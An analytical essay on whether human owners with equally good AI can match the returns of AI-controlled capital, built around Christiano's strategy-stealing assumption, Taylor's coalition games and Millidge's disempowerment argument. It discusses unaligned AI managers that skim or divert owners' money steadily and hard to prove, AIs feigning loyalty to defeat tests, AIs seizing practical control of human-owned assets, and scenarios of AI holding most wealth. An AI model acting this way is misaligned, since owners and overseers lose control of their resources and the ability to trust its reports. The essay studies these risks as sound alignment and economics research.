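# Whether human owners with the same AI tools can match the returns of AI-controlled capital

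## What is being compared, and how a difference in growth compounds

The parity claim holds that if artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to control capital of their own, human owners can use equally good AI and so earn the same returns. Any lasting difference, on this view, must come from what humans pay to supervise their AI and what they spend on themselves. Capital here means wealth that earns an income, such as shares, buildings, machines, patents or computer chips. The claim is a reply to some writers who expect AI systems to invest faster and more cleverly than people can, so that most of the world's wealth would eventually come under AI control.

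In a simple hypothetical case, copies of the same AI model run two funds of $100 million each. One fund belongs to a woman who wants her money to grow and also wants to live off it. The AI running the other fund invests for its own ends. Both copies have access to the same news and can place the same trades, so before costs there is no obvious reason for one fund to beat the other. But the woman wants to review large decisions before they go through, she can't be certain that her AI always acts in her interest, and she withdraws money to spend. Each of these slows her fund's growth. The dispute is about how much they slow it, and whether anything else makes the two funds grow at different rates.

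A fund's return is its gain over a year as a share of its value. Consumption is spending on anything other than growing or protecting the wealth, and the owner reinvests whatever she doesn't consume. If a fund returns 8% and its owner consumes 3% of it, it grows by 5%. AI systems may consume too. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive imagines an AI that wants paperclips, so it works, invests and buys them with the proceeds. Those paperclips are consumption, just as the house by the sea is. An AI is aligned if it tries to do what its owner wants, and unaligned if it pursues other ends. The woman's AI has to be aligned, or close to it, for her to benefit much from its skill.

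### Owning, controlling and directing

An AI could control capital as its legal owner. Guive argues that AIs should be able to earn wages, hold property and invest, and that humans might in time become pure rentiers, people who live entirely off what they own. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, likewise propose that AIs should be able to make contracts and hold property, as corporations can.

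An AI could also control assets that a person or company still legally owns. The AI would direct the money according to its own aims, and the owner could not in practice change that. Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, thinks humans could lose practical control this way well before they lose ownership. Investors already know much less than managers about how a firm works, and an investor with small stakes in many firms has little reason to watch any one of them. AI managers would have the further advantages of speed, more information and better coordination among themselves. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (an AIA is an "artificially intelligent agent"), draws a parallel with today's high-tech corporations, which accumulate wealth while their shareholders have very limited rights of control. The parallel is only partial, because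 a shareholder whom management ignores can still sell her shares and spend the money, while an owner whose AI has taken control might be unable to do even that.

In the remaining arrangement, a human directs the AI: she sets its aims and can overrule or replace it, though she may leave nearly all daily decisions to it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in a survey chapter on the economics of AI agents, consider a coming decade in which agents carry out long and complex tasks with little direct human oversight. Such an agent could be running a human's fund or its own. Which one it is depends on whether the human could intervene and have her decision take effect, however little she oversees the agent.

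AI-controlled capital therefore includes both the assets an AI legally owns and the assets it controls under someone else's name. Human-directed capital is capital that a human still controls. Official ownership figures could show humans holding everything even when AIs already controlled much of it. The boundary between the two is blurry. If the woman's AI skims a little off her fund, she still directs the fund, though her manager is expensive. She has stopped directing it if the AI decides where all the money goes and she can't tell, whatever her contract allows her to do.

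### The arithmetic of relative wealth

Write A for AI-controlled capital and H for human-directed capital, A0 and H0 for the amounts at the start, and gA and gH for their yearly growth rates after all costs and consumption. If the rates hold steady for t years, A grows to A0 × exp(gA × t) and H to H0 × exp(gH × t), where exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Dividing one by the other gives

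A/H = (A0/H0) × exp((gA − gH)t)

The exponent contains only the difference between the two growth rates, gA − gH, which is the growth gap. Growth of 5% against 3% therefore shifts the shares exactly as fast as growth of 35% against 33%.

Suppose AI-controlled capital starts at 1% of the total, so its ratio to the rest is 1 to 99. It reaches half the total when that ratio is 1, which requires exp((gA − gH)t) to reach 99. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so this takes about 4.6/(gA − gH) years, which is about 230 years if the difference in growth rates is 2 percentage points a year and about 23 years if it is 20 points.

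| Growth gap (percentage points a year) | Years to 10% of all capital | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 460 | 679 |
| 2 | 120 | 230 | 340 |
| 5 | 48 | 92 | 136 |
| 20 | 12 | 23 | 34 |

The starting share matters less than one might guess. If AI-controlled capital began at 0.1% instead of 1%, a gap of 2 points would bring it to half in about 345 years, which is half as long again for a start ten times smaller. Halving the gap doubles the wait. (These rates compound continuously. With ordinary yearly rates of 7% and 5% the wait is about 244 years, and with 25% and 5% about 26.)

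Returns vary from year to year, and the formula can account for this. In *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018) model two investors who each split their money between two assets with random returns. An investor's share of the joint wealth depends on her starting share and on the average difference between the logarithms of the two investors' yearly growth factors (1.08 for a gain of 8%). This is the formula above with an average in place of a constant gap. The logarithms are needed because returns compound. A fund that gains 50% one year and loses 40% the next has an average return of 5%, yet it turns $100 into $90. So gA and gH have to be growth rates rather than average returns.

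The simple version assumes a lasting gap in growth rates, which a small holder needs to reach a majority. If AI-controlled capital outgrew human-directed capital by 20 points a year for five years and then lost its edge, its share would rise from 1% to about 2.7% and stop there.

Capital can also change hands. Millidge argues that the old owners of an economy always fail to capture some of the new value, and that this loss repeats in every round of growth. If humans lost 1% of their share in each round and never won any back, they would have half their original share after 69 rounds, even if both sides earned identical returns on what they held. He thinks the actual loss is far larger, with incumbents probably keeping less than half of the new value, but he gives no measurement for this. An AI that earns wages and saves them also adds to its capital without earning a higher return. The two-fund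 comparison deliberately excludes such flows, so it can't fully predict who ends up owning what.

### A smaller share of a larger fortune

An investor can get richer while their share of total wealth shrinks. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on how AI systems might outcompete humans, gives the example of two investment firms that start with $50 each. One doubles its money every year and the other triples it. After ten years the slower firm has about $51,000 and the faster one nearly $3 million. The slower firm is a thousand times richer than it was, but its share of their combined wealth has dropped from half to under 2%.

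The same thing happens at less extreme rates. If human-directed capital grows at 5% a year and AI-controlled capital at 25%, again from a 99-to-1 start, human wealth roughly triples in 23 years but falls to half of the total. After 46 years it is about ten times its original size but makes up 1% of the total.

Which of these numbers matters depends on what one wants wealth for. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality among humans once AI can do all work, advises people who care about their place in the future distribution to save nearly everything. Someone who cares about an absolute budget can ignore that advice. Millidge expects humans to live far better than today while their share shrinks towards zero. He compares them with the descendants of European aristocrats, who have modern medicine and travel but no longer run their countries. In his account, humans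 lose control over the future, and their share is the right measure of that loss.

Human owners whose share of wealth shrinks can still be better off in absolute terms, but only if the things they buy stay affordable. Korinek's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Darden School of Business) describes humans and machines as economic agents that both use up scarce resources, such as food for humans and electricity for machines. In its account, machines take a growing share of those resources as they become orders of magnitude more productive, and most humans fall below subsistence. This absolute loss would fall hardest on people who live by their labour, while owners of land or energy might gain from the rising prices. Still, a fortune that has tripled in dollars buys less land than before if the price of land has gone up tenfold. Growth rates here therefore have to be adjusted for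 inflation, and even then a general price index could miss a sharp rise in the price of the few things people can't do without.

### Where a growth gap could come from

The growth gap can be split into five terms, each in percentage points a year:

gA − gH = access + agency + oversight + consumption + residual

- Access is the return humans miss because their AI models, chips, data or investment openings are worse than those behind AI-controlled capital.
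- Agency is what owners lose because someone else manages their assets: the cost of monitoring the manager, the cost of guarantees, and whatever loss remains despite both.
- Oversight is the return that slips away while the AI's work waits for a human to review it or decide.
- Consumption is the human consumption rate minus the AI's.
- The residual is everything else, including a different appetite for risk, threats that only one side would make, and laws that treat the two sides differently.

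Each of the five terms is a difference between human owners and AI-controlled capital. An AI that hires other AIs, or that can't fully trust its own copies, has agency costs too, so only the amount by which human owners' agency costs exceed the AI's counts. A term can also be negative, meaning that it favours human owners. Trammell and Patel point out that large private investors can invest in fast-growing firms that are closed to small investors. Since humans start with nearly all the capital, the access term could favour the largest human fortunes for quite some time.

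Agency and oversight costs are easy to count twice. A reviewer's salary is an agency cost, while money lost because a trade waited too long for review is an oversight cost. An owner who approves fewer decisions loses less to delay but may lose more to a manager who makes mistakes or serves itself.

In an invented example, both funds could earn 12% a year. The AI consumes 1%, so its fund grows at 11%. The woman loses half a point to agency costs and half a point to waiting, and she consumes 3%, so her fund grows at 8%. Her higher consumption accounts for 2 points of the 3-point gap. If all human-directed capital grew at her rate, AI-controlled capital would go from 1% to half of the total in about 153 years. If human owners all cut their consumption to 1%, the gap would be 1 point and the same rise would take about 460 years.

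In these terms the parity claim says that access and the residual are both zero. For human owners and AI-controlled capital with equal budgets and equally good AI,

gA − gH = agency + oversight + consumption

The parity claim is weaker than the claim that humans would keep their share. The woman in the invented example satisfies it, yet her share shrinks every year. The parity claim is also about lasting differences, so a temporary head start doesn't refute it.

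Trammell and Patel make a similar claim about rich and poor humans, rather than humans and AIs. They argue that once AIs do the investing, everyone who spends a given sum on investment advice will get the best advice that sum can buy. They add that a firm with years of private knowledge might get more out of the same AI until that knowledge goes stale, and that advice may cost proportionally less for a large fortune than for a small one. They also list the conditions for income inequality to settle at a fixed level after full automation: everyone has the same tax rate, saving rate and interest rate, and no one's wealth is subject to shocks. They expect saving rates and interest rates to differ between people.

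A commenter on Millidge's essay makes a stronger claim that drops the agency term as well. The commenter argues that with a competitive solution to alignment, owners would have no disloyal managers and no information disadvantage against unaligned AI, and humans would probably keep most of the capital as long as nobody resorted to violence. The general idea behind both versions is AI researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption that a group of humans can match whatever an unaligned AI with similar resources does to gain influence.

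The exact wording of the parity claim matters when owners choose how much risk to take. A human owner can instruct her AI to take the same risks that an AI-controlled fund takes. If she prefers less risk and her fund grows more slowly as a result, the residual is above zero and the parity claim is false of her, even though nothing stopped her from matching the other fund.

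## The argument that human owners can copy an AI's strategy

The reasoning behind the parity claim comes from a broader argument about influence over the future, in which money is only one kind of influence. In outline, humans start with most of the world's resources and could divide them into portions as large as whatever an AI controls. If each portion then grows as fast as the AI's does, the AI's share stays where it is. Applied to capital, the argument has five premises:

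1. Human owners can get AI that is as capable as the AI that controls capital of its own.
2. Their AI works for them.
3. For anything the rival AI does to make its wealth grow, the owners' AI can do something equivalent with the owners' money.
4. What this earns is wealth that the owners can use as they like.
5. The same strategy, run with the same amount of money, has the same expected return no matter who runs it.

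Equal returns follow from these. Stable shares of total wealth don't, unless human owners also reinvest as much as the AI does.

### Taylor's symmetry argument

Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* gives the argument a mathematical form. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and a rule divides one unit of value among the players, giving nobody a negative portion. The rule may also depend on a fact the players don't know. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions swaps their portions and changes nothing else.

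Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) uses the example of an unaligned AI that controls 1% of the world's resources while humans control the other 99%. This can be modeled as a game with 100 players who each control 1%, one playing for the AI and 99 for the humans. The AI chooses its action using some policy, which may involve chance, and each human player independently follows the same policy. By symmetry, each player can expect a 1/100 share, so the humans together can expect 99/100. This holds even if the humans don't understand some relevant fact about the world, because a policy that happens to suit the world suits all 100 players equally.

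In Taylor's general version, the humans have at least k times as many players as their rival, where k is a whole number. They form k teams of the rival's size, and each team copies the rival. Any players left over can do what they like. The rival then expects at most 1/(k + 1) of the value, which leaves the humans with at least k/(k + 1). With three quarters of the players, the humans can therefore secure three quarters of the value. But with 66% of the players they can secure only half, because they can form just one full team.

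A comment under Taylor's post points out that no better guarantee holds for every game. For example, three humans and two rivals might each write down a number from an enormous range. Players who match exactly one other player share the prize, or everyone shares it if nobody does. The rivals secretly agree on a number. The humans can form only one matching pair, so they expect about half the prize despite being 60% of the players. Human owners of capital lose less than this, at least where returns don't depend much on a fund's size, because they can invest any money left over at nearly the same rate.

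A minority has no such guarantee. Suppose that the whole prize goes to the players who chose the most popular action. If a majority secretly agrees on one action, picked at random from a great many, it takes nearly everything. A minority that understands this strategy still can't use it, because its own agreed action will never be the most popular one. Taylor concludes that only majorities can have good general strategies. Human owners can therefore rely on the argument only while they hold most of the wealth. If AI-controlled capital ever passed half of the total, through gifts, theft or a few decades of faster growth, humans could no longer count on symmetry to keep the rest.

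The guarantee also applies only to expected shares. If 99 human groups copy the AI in a winner-take-all contest, there is a 99% chance that one of the groups wins everything and a 1% chance that the AI does. The groups could agree beforehand to split the winnings evenly, but they would still have a 1% chance of ending up with nothing.

The 99 groups don't otherwise have to coordinate. A small rival might be able to spy on a large coalition more easily than the coalition can spy on it, but Taylor answers that her copying policy doesn't rely on a secret shared by the whole majority. Each group only needs to keep its plans among its own members, and it has no more members than the rival does. This helps the parity claim, which is about separate owners who each look after their own money.

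If 99 funds copy an AI's profitable trade, they will compete the profit away. In Taylor's game, this crowding reduces the AI's returns as much as anyone's, because all the players make the same trade at once. Crowding would hurt the copiers more if the AI traded first and they followed a week later, because the advantage in a market often comes entirely from being early.

Taylor herself raises a different difficulty, which is that the best way to gather resources in the real world depends on where one is. An AI that owns land beside a cheap power station might build a data centre there, and a human owner can't build on the same plot. But the owner could copy the general strategy of looking for the best use of whatever land they have. Taylor therefore suggests treating an action as a way of turning one's situation into a strategy for gathering resources. She adds that it isn't obvious how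 to interpret another agent's behaviour this way in order to copy it.

### From a game to a bank account

Taylor's result applies to players who are interchangeable by definition, which humans and AIs are not. To extend it to the real world, Christiano introduces the strategy-stealing assumption: for any plan an unaligned AI might follow to shape the distant future, a group of humans of about the same size has a corresponding plan that wins them roughly as much flexible influence. The name comes from a type of proof in game theory in which one player adopts the strategy that the other could have used.

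An AI's strategy looks easiest to copy when the goal is to make money. An aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one does, Christiano writes, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead". He thinks the same is true of most ways of gathering resources. He contrasts this with a parliament that has obscure rules, where some procedural manoeuvre happens to favour one set of values. People with other values can't use that manoeuvre. At most they could try to set up a parliament with different rules, and he isn't sure that strategy-stealing would be possible even then. Shares and bonds, by contrast, pay the same whatever their holder's values.

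The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run. An AI that cares only about paperclips can plan for them from the first day. A human owner needs assets she can decide how to use later, such as a stake in a steelworks rather than a stock of paperclips. In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai objected that the unaligned AI is pursuing one particular goal, not influence, and that an aligned AI has no such goal to use in the same planning process. Christiano replied that the assumption is precisely that good plans for a long-run goal can be translated into plans for acquiring flexible influence.

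It seems fairly safe to assume that human owners can copy an AI's investment strategy while both sides are still reinvesting, because both want the largest fortune they can get, whatever it is for. Copying could work less well later. An AI that knows it will need iron in forty years can commit to a mine today, while an owner who hasn't decided what she wants may have to pay to keep her options open. Once an AI that wants paperclips starts making them, human owners have no reason to copy it. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* treats this as harmless to everyone else's position, because turning resources into paperclips gives the AI no further power.

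Christiano has his own reason for thinking that a majority can copy a minority but not the reverse. Some strategies work by helping others who share one's values, such as by preferring them as business partners. Anyone whose values are at least as common can copy this. Humans who hold 99% of the resources would easily find human partners, while an AI with 1% that dealt only with its own kind would find few. But the advantage depends on having common values, so a human owner with very unusual aims would lack it too.

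Critics of the argument often ask how people could copy a strategy that they can't see or can't understand. Hedge funds hide their methods, as *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* notes, and even a method that leaks may be useless to a fund without the engineers to run it. Christiano replied to Dai that the aligned AI uses whatever procedure the rival used to find its strategy, so it doesn't need to observe the rival and imitate it. Two copies of one model, given the same data and the same instruction to make money, should produce plans of about the same quality, even with no information about what the other is doing.

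This makes the argument considerably stronger, but also makes it depend more on premise 1 and less on premise 3. A human owner doesn't have to understand the strategy if her AI could have found it unaided, but her AI must then be as good as the rival and have comparable data and computing power. In the hedge-fund example, a fund could match a competitor if it had the competitor's code and data, but not if it knew only that the competitor trains a large model on past prices. A fund that is already very competent needs neither the code nor the data and can work from only the instruction to make as much money as possible.

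Christiano writes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation that one can basically act as if it were, and then study the ways it could fail. For him, the assumption reduces what AI alignment has to achieve. Researchers need to build an AI that lets people keep pace in acquiring flexible influence, so that people can make up their minds later. The AI doesn't have to know what humanity ultimately wants or beat every unaligned rival.

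Many readers were less confident. In a poll attached to the post, 23 people estimated the probability that the approximation is good enough to act on. The median estimate was 28%, and only four people went above 50%. The poll is weak evidence about investment returns because the respondents were self-selected and were rating a claim about every kind of influence over the long run.

### Eleven ways it could fail

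Christiano lists eleven cases in which the assumption might fail. Most concern influence in general, and some do not affect what capital earns. The last column below is this report's addition and applies his list to returns.

| Christiano's case | What could go wrong | Effect on human owners' returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI alignment | Capable AI pursues ends other than its owner's | Direct |
| 2. Value drift over generations | Heirs want different things from their ancestors | None |
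| 3. Other alignment problems | Institutions follow agendas of their own, such as short-term metrics | Direct, if the institution manages the money |
| 4. Human fragility | People need to stay alive, so a rival can threaten them | Indirect, through the cost of protection |
| 5. Persuasion as fragility | A rival changes what the owner wants | Indirect, through bad instructions |
| 6. Asymmetric persuasion | Simple ideologies win converts more easily than subtle values | None |
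| 7. Value-sensitive bargaining | A minority threatens to destroy what the majority cares about | Indirect, through concessions |
| 8. Recklessness | An agent indifferent to catastrophe takes productive risks that others avoid | Direct |
| 9. Short-term unity and coordination | Agents with explicit, simple aims cooperate more efficiently | Direct |
| 10. Simulations | Some influence may run through simulated civilisations | None |
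| 11. Other preferences | People care about the present, and about how they earn their money | Direct for scruples; spending counts as consumption |

Value drift has no effect on returns because a fund earns the same whether the heirs support the opera or a football club. But Christiano considers it the most obvious way that strategy-stealing failed in the past, because a sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future could do little to enforce them.

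In a comment under the same post, Lukas Finnveden grouped most of the cases by cause. It is inherently easier to gather influence for some goals than for others, for example because an AI or institution is easier to build when someone can check its results. People also want things besides long-term influence. Finally, Taylor's proof needs a fixed total, which the real world doesn't have. A player in her game can't destroy part of the prize, threaten to do so, or leave the others to pay for something that benefits everybody. Finnveden points out that small groups have less reason to contribute to public goods but benefit from them just as much. If human owners paid for a country's courts and defence, and AI-controlled capital also invested there, that capital could grow faster without investing any better.

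Economic growth alone, however, doesn't break the symmetry. If 100 identical funds follow the same policy in identical conditions, their expected gains are equal whether the economy is growing, shrinking or staying the same size. Premise 5 fails only if the funds are treated differently, or if one of them can do something that the others can't or won't.

### When the owner's AI is not aligned

Christiano considers alignment the most important way strategy-stealing is likely to fail. Suppose people learn to build very capable AI before they learn to give it the aims they want, and every such AI ends up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips. Building one is then an excellent plan for anyone who wants paperclips but a terrible one for everyone else. Humans can see the strategy and have the means to carry it out, but they can't direct the results to their own ends. Premise 2 therefore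 fails, and premise 4 with it.

For an investor, the failure may be only partial. Suppose the best AI available could earn 12% a year on any fund. The woman from the earlier example could hire a copy of it, but she suspects that it would divert some of the money to its own purposes. She could instead use an older model that she trusts and that earns 9%. If she hires the better model and it diverts 2% of the fund each year, she is left with 10%, and her loss is an agency cost. If she uses the older model, she loses three points because her AI is worse than the one behind AI-controlled capital, so the loss counts under access. A failure of alignment can therefore appear in either term of the growth gap, depending on how the owner responds to it. She may not be able to choose well between the two models, because she can see the older model's 9% return on a statement but doesn't know how much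 the better model would divert.

Where the diverted money goes also matters a great deal. Suppose humans direct 99% of all capital and AI systems control the other 1%, all capital earns 12% a year, nobody consumes anything, and every human fund has 2% diverted each year. If that money is wasted, AI-controlled capital grows 2 points faster and takes about 230 years to reach half of all wealth. If it goes to AI-controlled funds, they reach half in about 34 years. Their share roughly triples in the first year, from 1% to 3%, because 2% of the human total is about twice what they started with.

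So the growth gap understates the danger from disloyal managers. It compares how fast two existing fortunes grow, but in this example money also moves from the human owners' fortune to the AI's. The example is crude, since it assumes that every human owner loses money at the same rate and that nobody stops the loss for three decades. But one would expect a manager that wanted to keep its position to cause a loss of about that size, steady and hard to prove.

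Christiano later commented on his own post that the list should probably include a related failure, in which people hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. This could happen even after researchers learn how to align AI, since many people might not bother to use the solution. Such a gift would increase the AI's share without changing anyone's rate of return.

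### An AI that is better at some aims than at others

An AI can be loyal and still serve some of its owner's aims much better than others. Evan Hubinger (2020) addressed this problem in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing*. Roughly, he defines a training method as compatible with strategy-stealing if it produces AI that is equally good at pursuing any aim its owner might want to give it. The definition applies to a single AI system, or the method that trained it, whereas Christiano's assumption is about a whole world of competing humans and AIs.

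To make this exact, Hubinger needs a way to compare success at very different aims. Take all the actions open to an AI, weighted so that simple ones count for more, and sort them by how well they serve some aim U. Let q be the smallest fraction for which a random pick from the top q of the list would serve U at least as well as the AI does. The AI's optimisation power for that aim, in bits, is

power = −log2(q)

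An AI that does as well as a random pick from the best eighth of the list has 3 bits, because halving the list three times leaves an eighth. Matching a random pick from the best thousandth takes about 10 bits, and from the best millionth about 20. Since the measure is a ranking, easy and hard aims count equally. An AI can score as high on curing ageing as on booking flights if it finds options that rank equally high among those available for each aim, even if it succeeds less reliably at curing ageing.

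Hubinger then considers using the method to train an AI for each aim in a set Y of aims that people might want their AI to pursue. The method is compatible with strategy-stealing if the resulting powers have a small standard deviation. If it yielded 20 bits of power for raising a company's profits and only 10 for leaving the world in good shape, it would fall well short.

Hubinger gives the example of an AI that tries to do whatever Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, tells it. Pichai presumably wants Google to make money. He also wants his family to be safe, other people to be happy and the world to be generally in good shape. Hubinger supposes that the AI is much better at making money than at achieving these other aims, since he thinks current training methods work best for aims that are easy to measure. Pichai might then give the AI a great deal of power so that it can make money,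 without realising that his other aims will lose out in the long run. Or he might realise this but have little choice, because Google's competitors use similar systems.

This doesn't seem to threaten equal returns at first, because money is about as easy to measure as anything people want, so an AI of this kind might invest very well. Pichai's fund could match an AI-controlled fund every year while he still lost much of what he wanted the money for. The parity claim would then be true of him even though the strategy-stealing assumption, at least in Hubinger's sense, was false.

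But an owner's instructions usually ask for more than a larger balance. Christiano told Dai that he would want to be able to instruct an aligned AI to make him money and then make sure that he remains in control of the company and its profits. Making money is easier to score than keeping him in control, and a fund that runs itself for its own ends doesn't have to keep any human in control. Time horizon may matter in a similar way, because share prices update every second but nobody can check for decades whether a firm was built to last. If training works best where feedback is quick, human owners with long horizons could be at a disadvantage, but so could an AI that invests for the distant future. The size of both effects is unknown, and Hubinger offers a definition but no measurements.

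### If alignment costs nothing

One commenter on Millidge's essay expects humans to keep most of the capital. The commenter assumes that alignment will be solved in a way that makes aligned AI as capable and as cheap to run as unaligned AI. On this view, humans wouldn't even need to ban unaligned AI.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that owning the capital of an automated economy would not be enough to keep people in charge of it. Millidge's main analogy is the landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began and lost its dominance within a century or two. Much of the new wealth was in factories and railways, and a large part of it went to the people who founded and ran them. The commenter counters that if the aristocrats had owned some percentage of the capital, and the same percentage of industrialists and workers had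 been wholly devoted to making the aristocrats richer, the new fortunes would have belonged to the aristocrats too.

This is a good reply to the claim that some value always goes to newcomers, because the newcomers would be working for the old owners. But equal returns are not enough. Human owners' share of the AI workers and founders must also be as large as their share of the capital. Suppose that half of all new value goes to capital and half to whoever founds and runs the new firms. If humans own 99% of the capital and 99% of the AI founders work for them, they get 99% of the new value. If only 90% of the founders work for them, they get 94.5%, and their share of total wealth falls even though every dollar they invest earns as much as an AI's dollar. Who employs the AI labour would probably depend on who controls the chips it runs on and whether AI systems may work for themselves.

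An argument about inequality among humans assumes this complication away. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, summarises the case that today's differences in wealth will become permanent. In this argument, AI takes over all labour, including entrepreneurs' work, so nobody can get ahead by founding a company. Everyone has roughly equally good AI investment advisers, so everyone earns the same rate of return and all existing fortunes grow at the same rate. The argument covers only human owners. Extending it to AI owners would require assuming that an AI founder also earns nothing beyond the return on its starting capital.

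The commenter also leaves out agency costs, which the parity claim allows for. This caution seems justified, because an owner can save on monitoring only if she has good reason to believe that her AI is loyal, and an AI that was only pretending to be loyal would try to give her the same impression. A competitive solution to alignment would therefore have to include a cheap and convincing test of loyalty. In the comments on Christiano's post, Dai raises the separate worry that an AI that defers to its owner will also carry out her mistakes.

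Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the post, accepted its conclusion in the case it describes. If humans have solved alignment, control 99% of the resources and aren't fighting among themselves, he expects them to keep controlling at least 99%. He was less sure how the world would reach that position. He usually worries about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned AI anyway, and in those he would expect AI systems to end up with most of the resources. He could imagine the 99-to-1 case arising if many AI systems improved gradually, people had mostly solved alignment, and a few unaligned systems appeared by accident or because someone built them on purpose.

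## Whether human owners would have the same tools

The argument for copying an AI's strategy starts from the premise that human owners can get equally capable AI. But an investor needs more than a capable model. Two owners have the same tools if they meet four conditions:

1. They can use the same AI model, with the same functions switched on.
2. They can spend as much on computing for each dollar they manage.
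3. They have the same information.
4. They can buy the same investments on the same terms.

If AI-controlled capital does better on any of these, the access term of the growth gap is above zero. But many differences in access don't depend on whether the owner is human. A billionaire may get better terms than a schoolteacher, and an AI with a billion dollars may get the same terms as the billionaire. The parity claim compares owners with equal budgets, so differences in access between large and small fortunes don't count against it.

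### The newest models

AI companies already sell different versions of one model to different customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, but its safeguards block risky cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and an older Claude model answers those requests instead. Organisations can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. Fable is becoming less restrictive. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1.

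These restrictions don't cover ordinary investment advice. An owner who wants to compare railway shares can use the same underlying model as a bank. But she might be at a disadvantage if she wanted it to assess a biotechnology firm's research or test the security of a company she planned to buy.

Access to AI models can change within weeks. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic first limited a model of this class to a handful of organisations, then released a public version, Fable 5, less than three months later. Within days, Anthropic suspended all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a government order that cited national security (Moon, *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Both were back by 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault,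 2026) reported that in over 99% of cases, a new filter stopped the trick that had prompted the order. A fund that relied on either model would have been without it for more than two weeks.

Owners who don't want to depend on a company's permission can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. In *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, which it compares to the step from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. On a test that involved photos of furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. None of these tests measures how well a model invests.

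The lag could grow if closed developers get better at preventing distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic says the techniques it now uses in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, according to Help Net Security.

Human owners probably have better access to AI tools at the moment. A bank can apply to a verification programme, while an AI acting for itself would have to persuade a company to serve it or find a model it could run alone, most likely an open model several months behind the leading ones.

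The advantage would reverse if the AI were the newest model. Developers run a new model internally before they sell it. If such a model gained control of some money before its release, no outside owner could hire an equally capable one. This is the clearest way humans and AIs could differ in access. *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, an essay about investing after everyone has powerful AI, describes a head start for humans instead, because the leading AI companies get the technology first and have their investors ready.

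### What a budget buys

Trammell and Patel claimed in December 2025 that equal budgets will eventually buy equally good investment advice. Their example of an early exception is an automated version of the trading firm Jane Street, whose private knowledge might let it earn more than an outsider who spends the same amount on the same model.

To show how such knowledge becomes outdated, they imagine the Knights Templar, who were large investors in the Middle Ages, arriving in the future with no special talent for using AI. The example is persuasive about old knowledge, but a trading firm also learns something new from every day's orders, which could keep it ahead for as long as it stays in business. An AI-controlled fund would have the same advantage only if it ran such a firm.

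Owners with equal AI budgets per dollar of capital can also have very different total budgets. Suppose a woman with $100 million and a saver with $10,000 each spend 0.1% of their wealth a year on AI advice. At Fable 5.2's standard price of $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), the saver's $10 buys 250,000 tokens and the woman's $100,000 buys 2.5 billion. A good analysis of a steel company costs the same whether one plans to invest $100 or $1 million in it, so the woman can afford thousands of analyses that the saver can't. She can also pay for Fable 5.2's fast mode, which produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, according to TechRadar's *It feels like working with another staff-level engineer*.

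If advice good enough to match the market leaders cost $100 a year, it would take 1% of a $10,000 saver's wealth every year but only 0.01% of a $1 million fund. This would hurt small owners but have little effect on total human wealth, because small owners hold so little of it. By Trammell and Patel's figures, the richest tenth of American households own 93% of the listed shares that households hold. Savers can also pool their money in a fund and split the cost of advice. An AI with $10,000 would face the same 1% cost as the human saver, and might find it harder to join a fund.

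### Returns on large and small fortunes

Human investors with unequal tools can earn very different returns. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) used tax records covering all Norwegian taxpayers from 2004 to 2015. Annual returns on net worth were about 18 percentage points higher for people at the 90th percentile of net worth than for people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. Debt probably explains a good part of this gap, since people who owed more than they owned had negative returns on average. *Wealth Inequality in the US* (Xavier, 2020) found a smaller gap in surveys from 1989 to 2019, with average annual returns rising from 3.6% at the 20th percentile of wealth to 8.3% at the 99th.

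Newer research suggests that this pattern isn't universal. Longmuir (2026) found no systematic link between returns and financial wealth in the Netherlands. Hayati's *Scale-Dependent Returns and the Interest Rate* found that richer households did not always earn higher returns in 70 years of American data. Hayati notes that other studies use data from after 1980, an unusual period in which interest rates fell. Falling rates raise the prices of long-lived assets, which benefits whoever owns the most of them.

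The reasons for the differences in returns matter more here than their size. Fagereng and colleagues contrast their results with a Swedish study by Bach, Calvet and Sodini, who think the rich earn higher returns mostly because they take more risk. In the Norwegian data, risk explains only part of the differences. Some people earned persistently higher returns than others even on insured bank deposits, where they took no risk. Fagereng and colleagues attribute this to traits such as financial sophistication and the ability to overcome inertia.

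A good AI adviser could supply both skill and attention. It would find a bank that paid more interest and move the money without delay. Cheap, capable AI should therefore narrow the part of the gap in returns that comes from skill and attention. It wouldn't remove the part that comes from taking more risk, or from investments that only the rich can buy.

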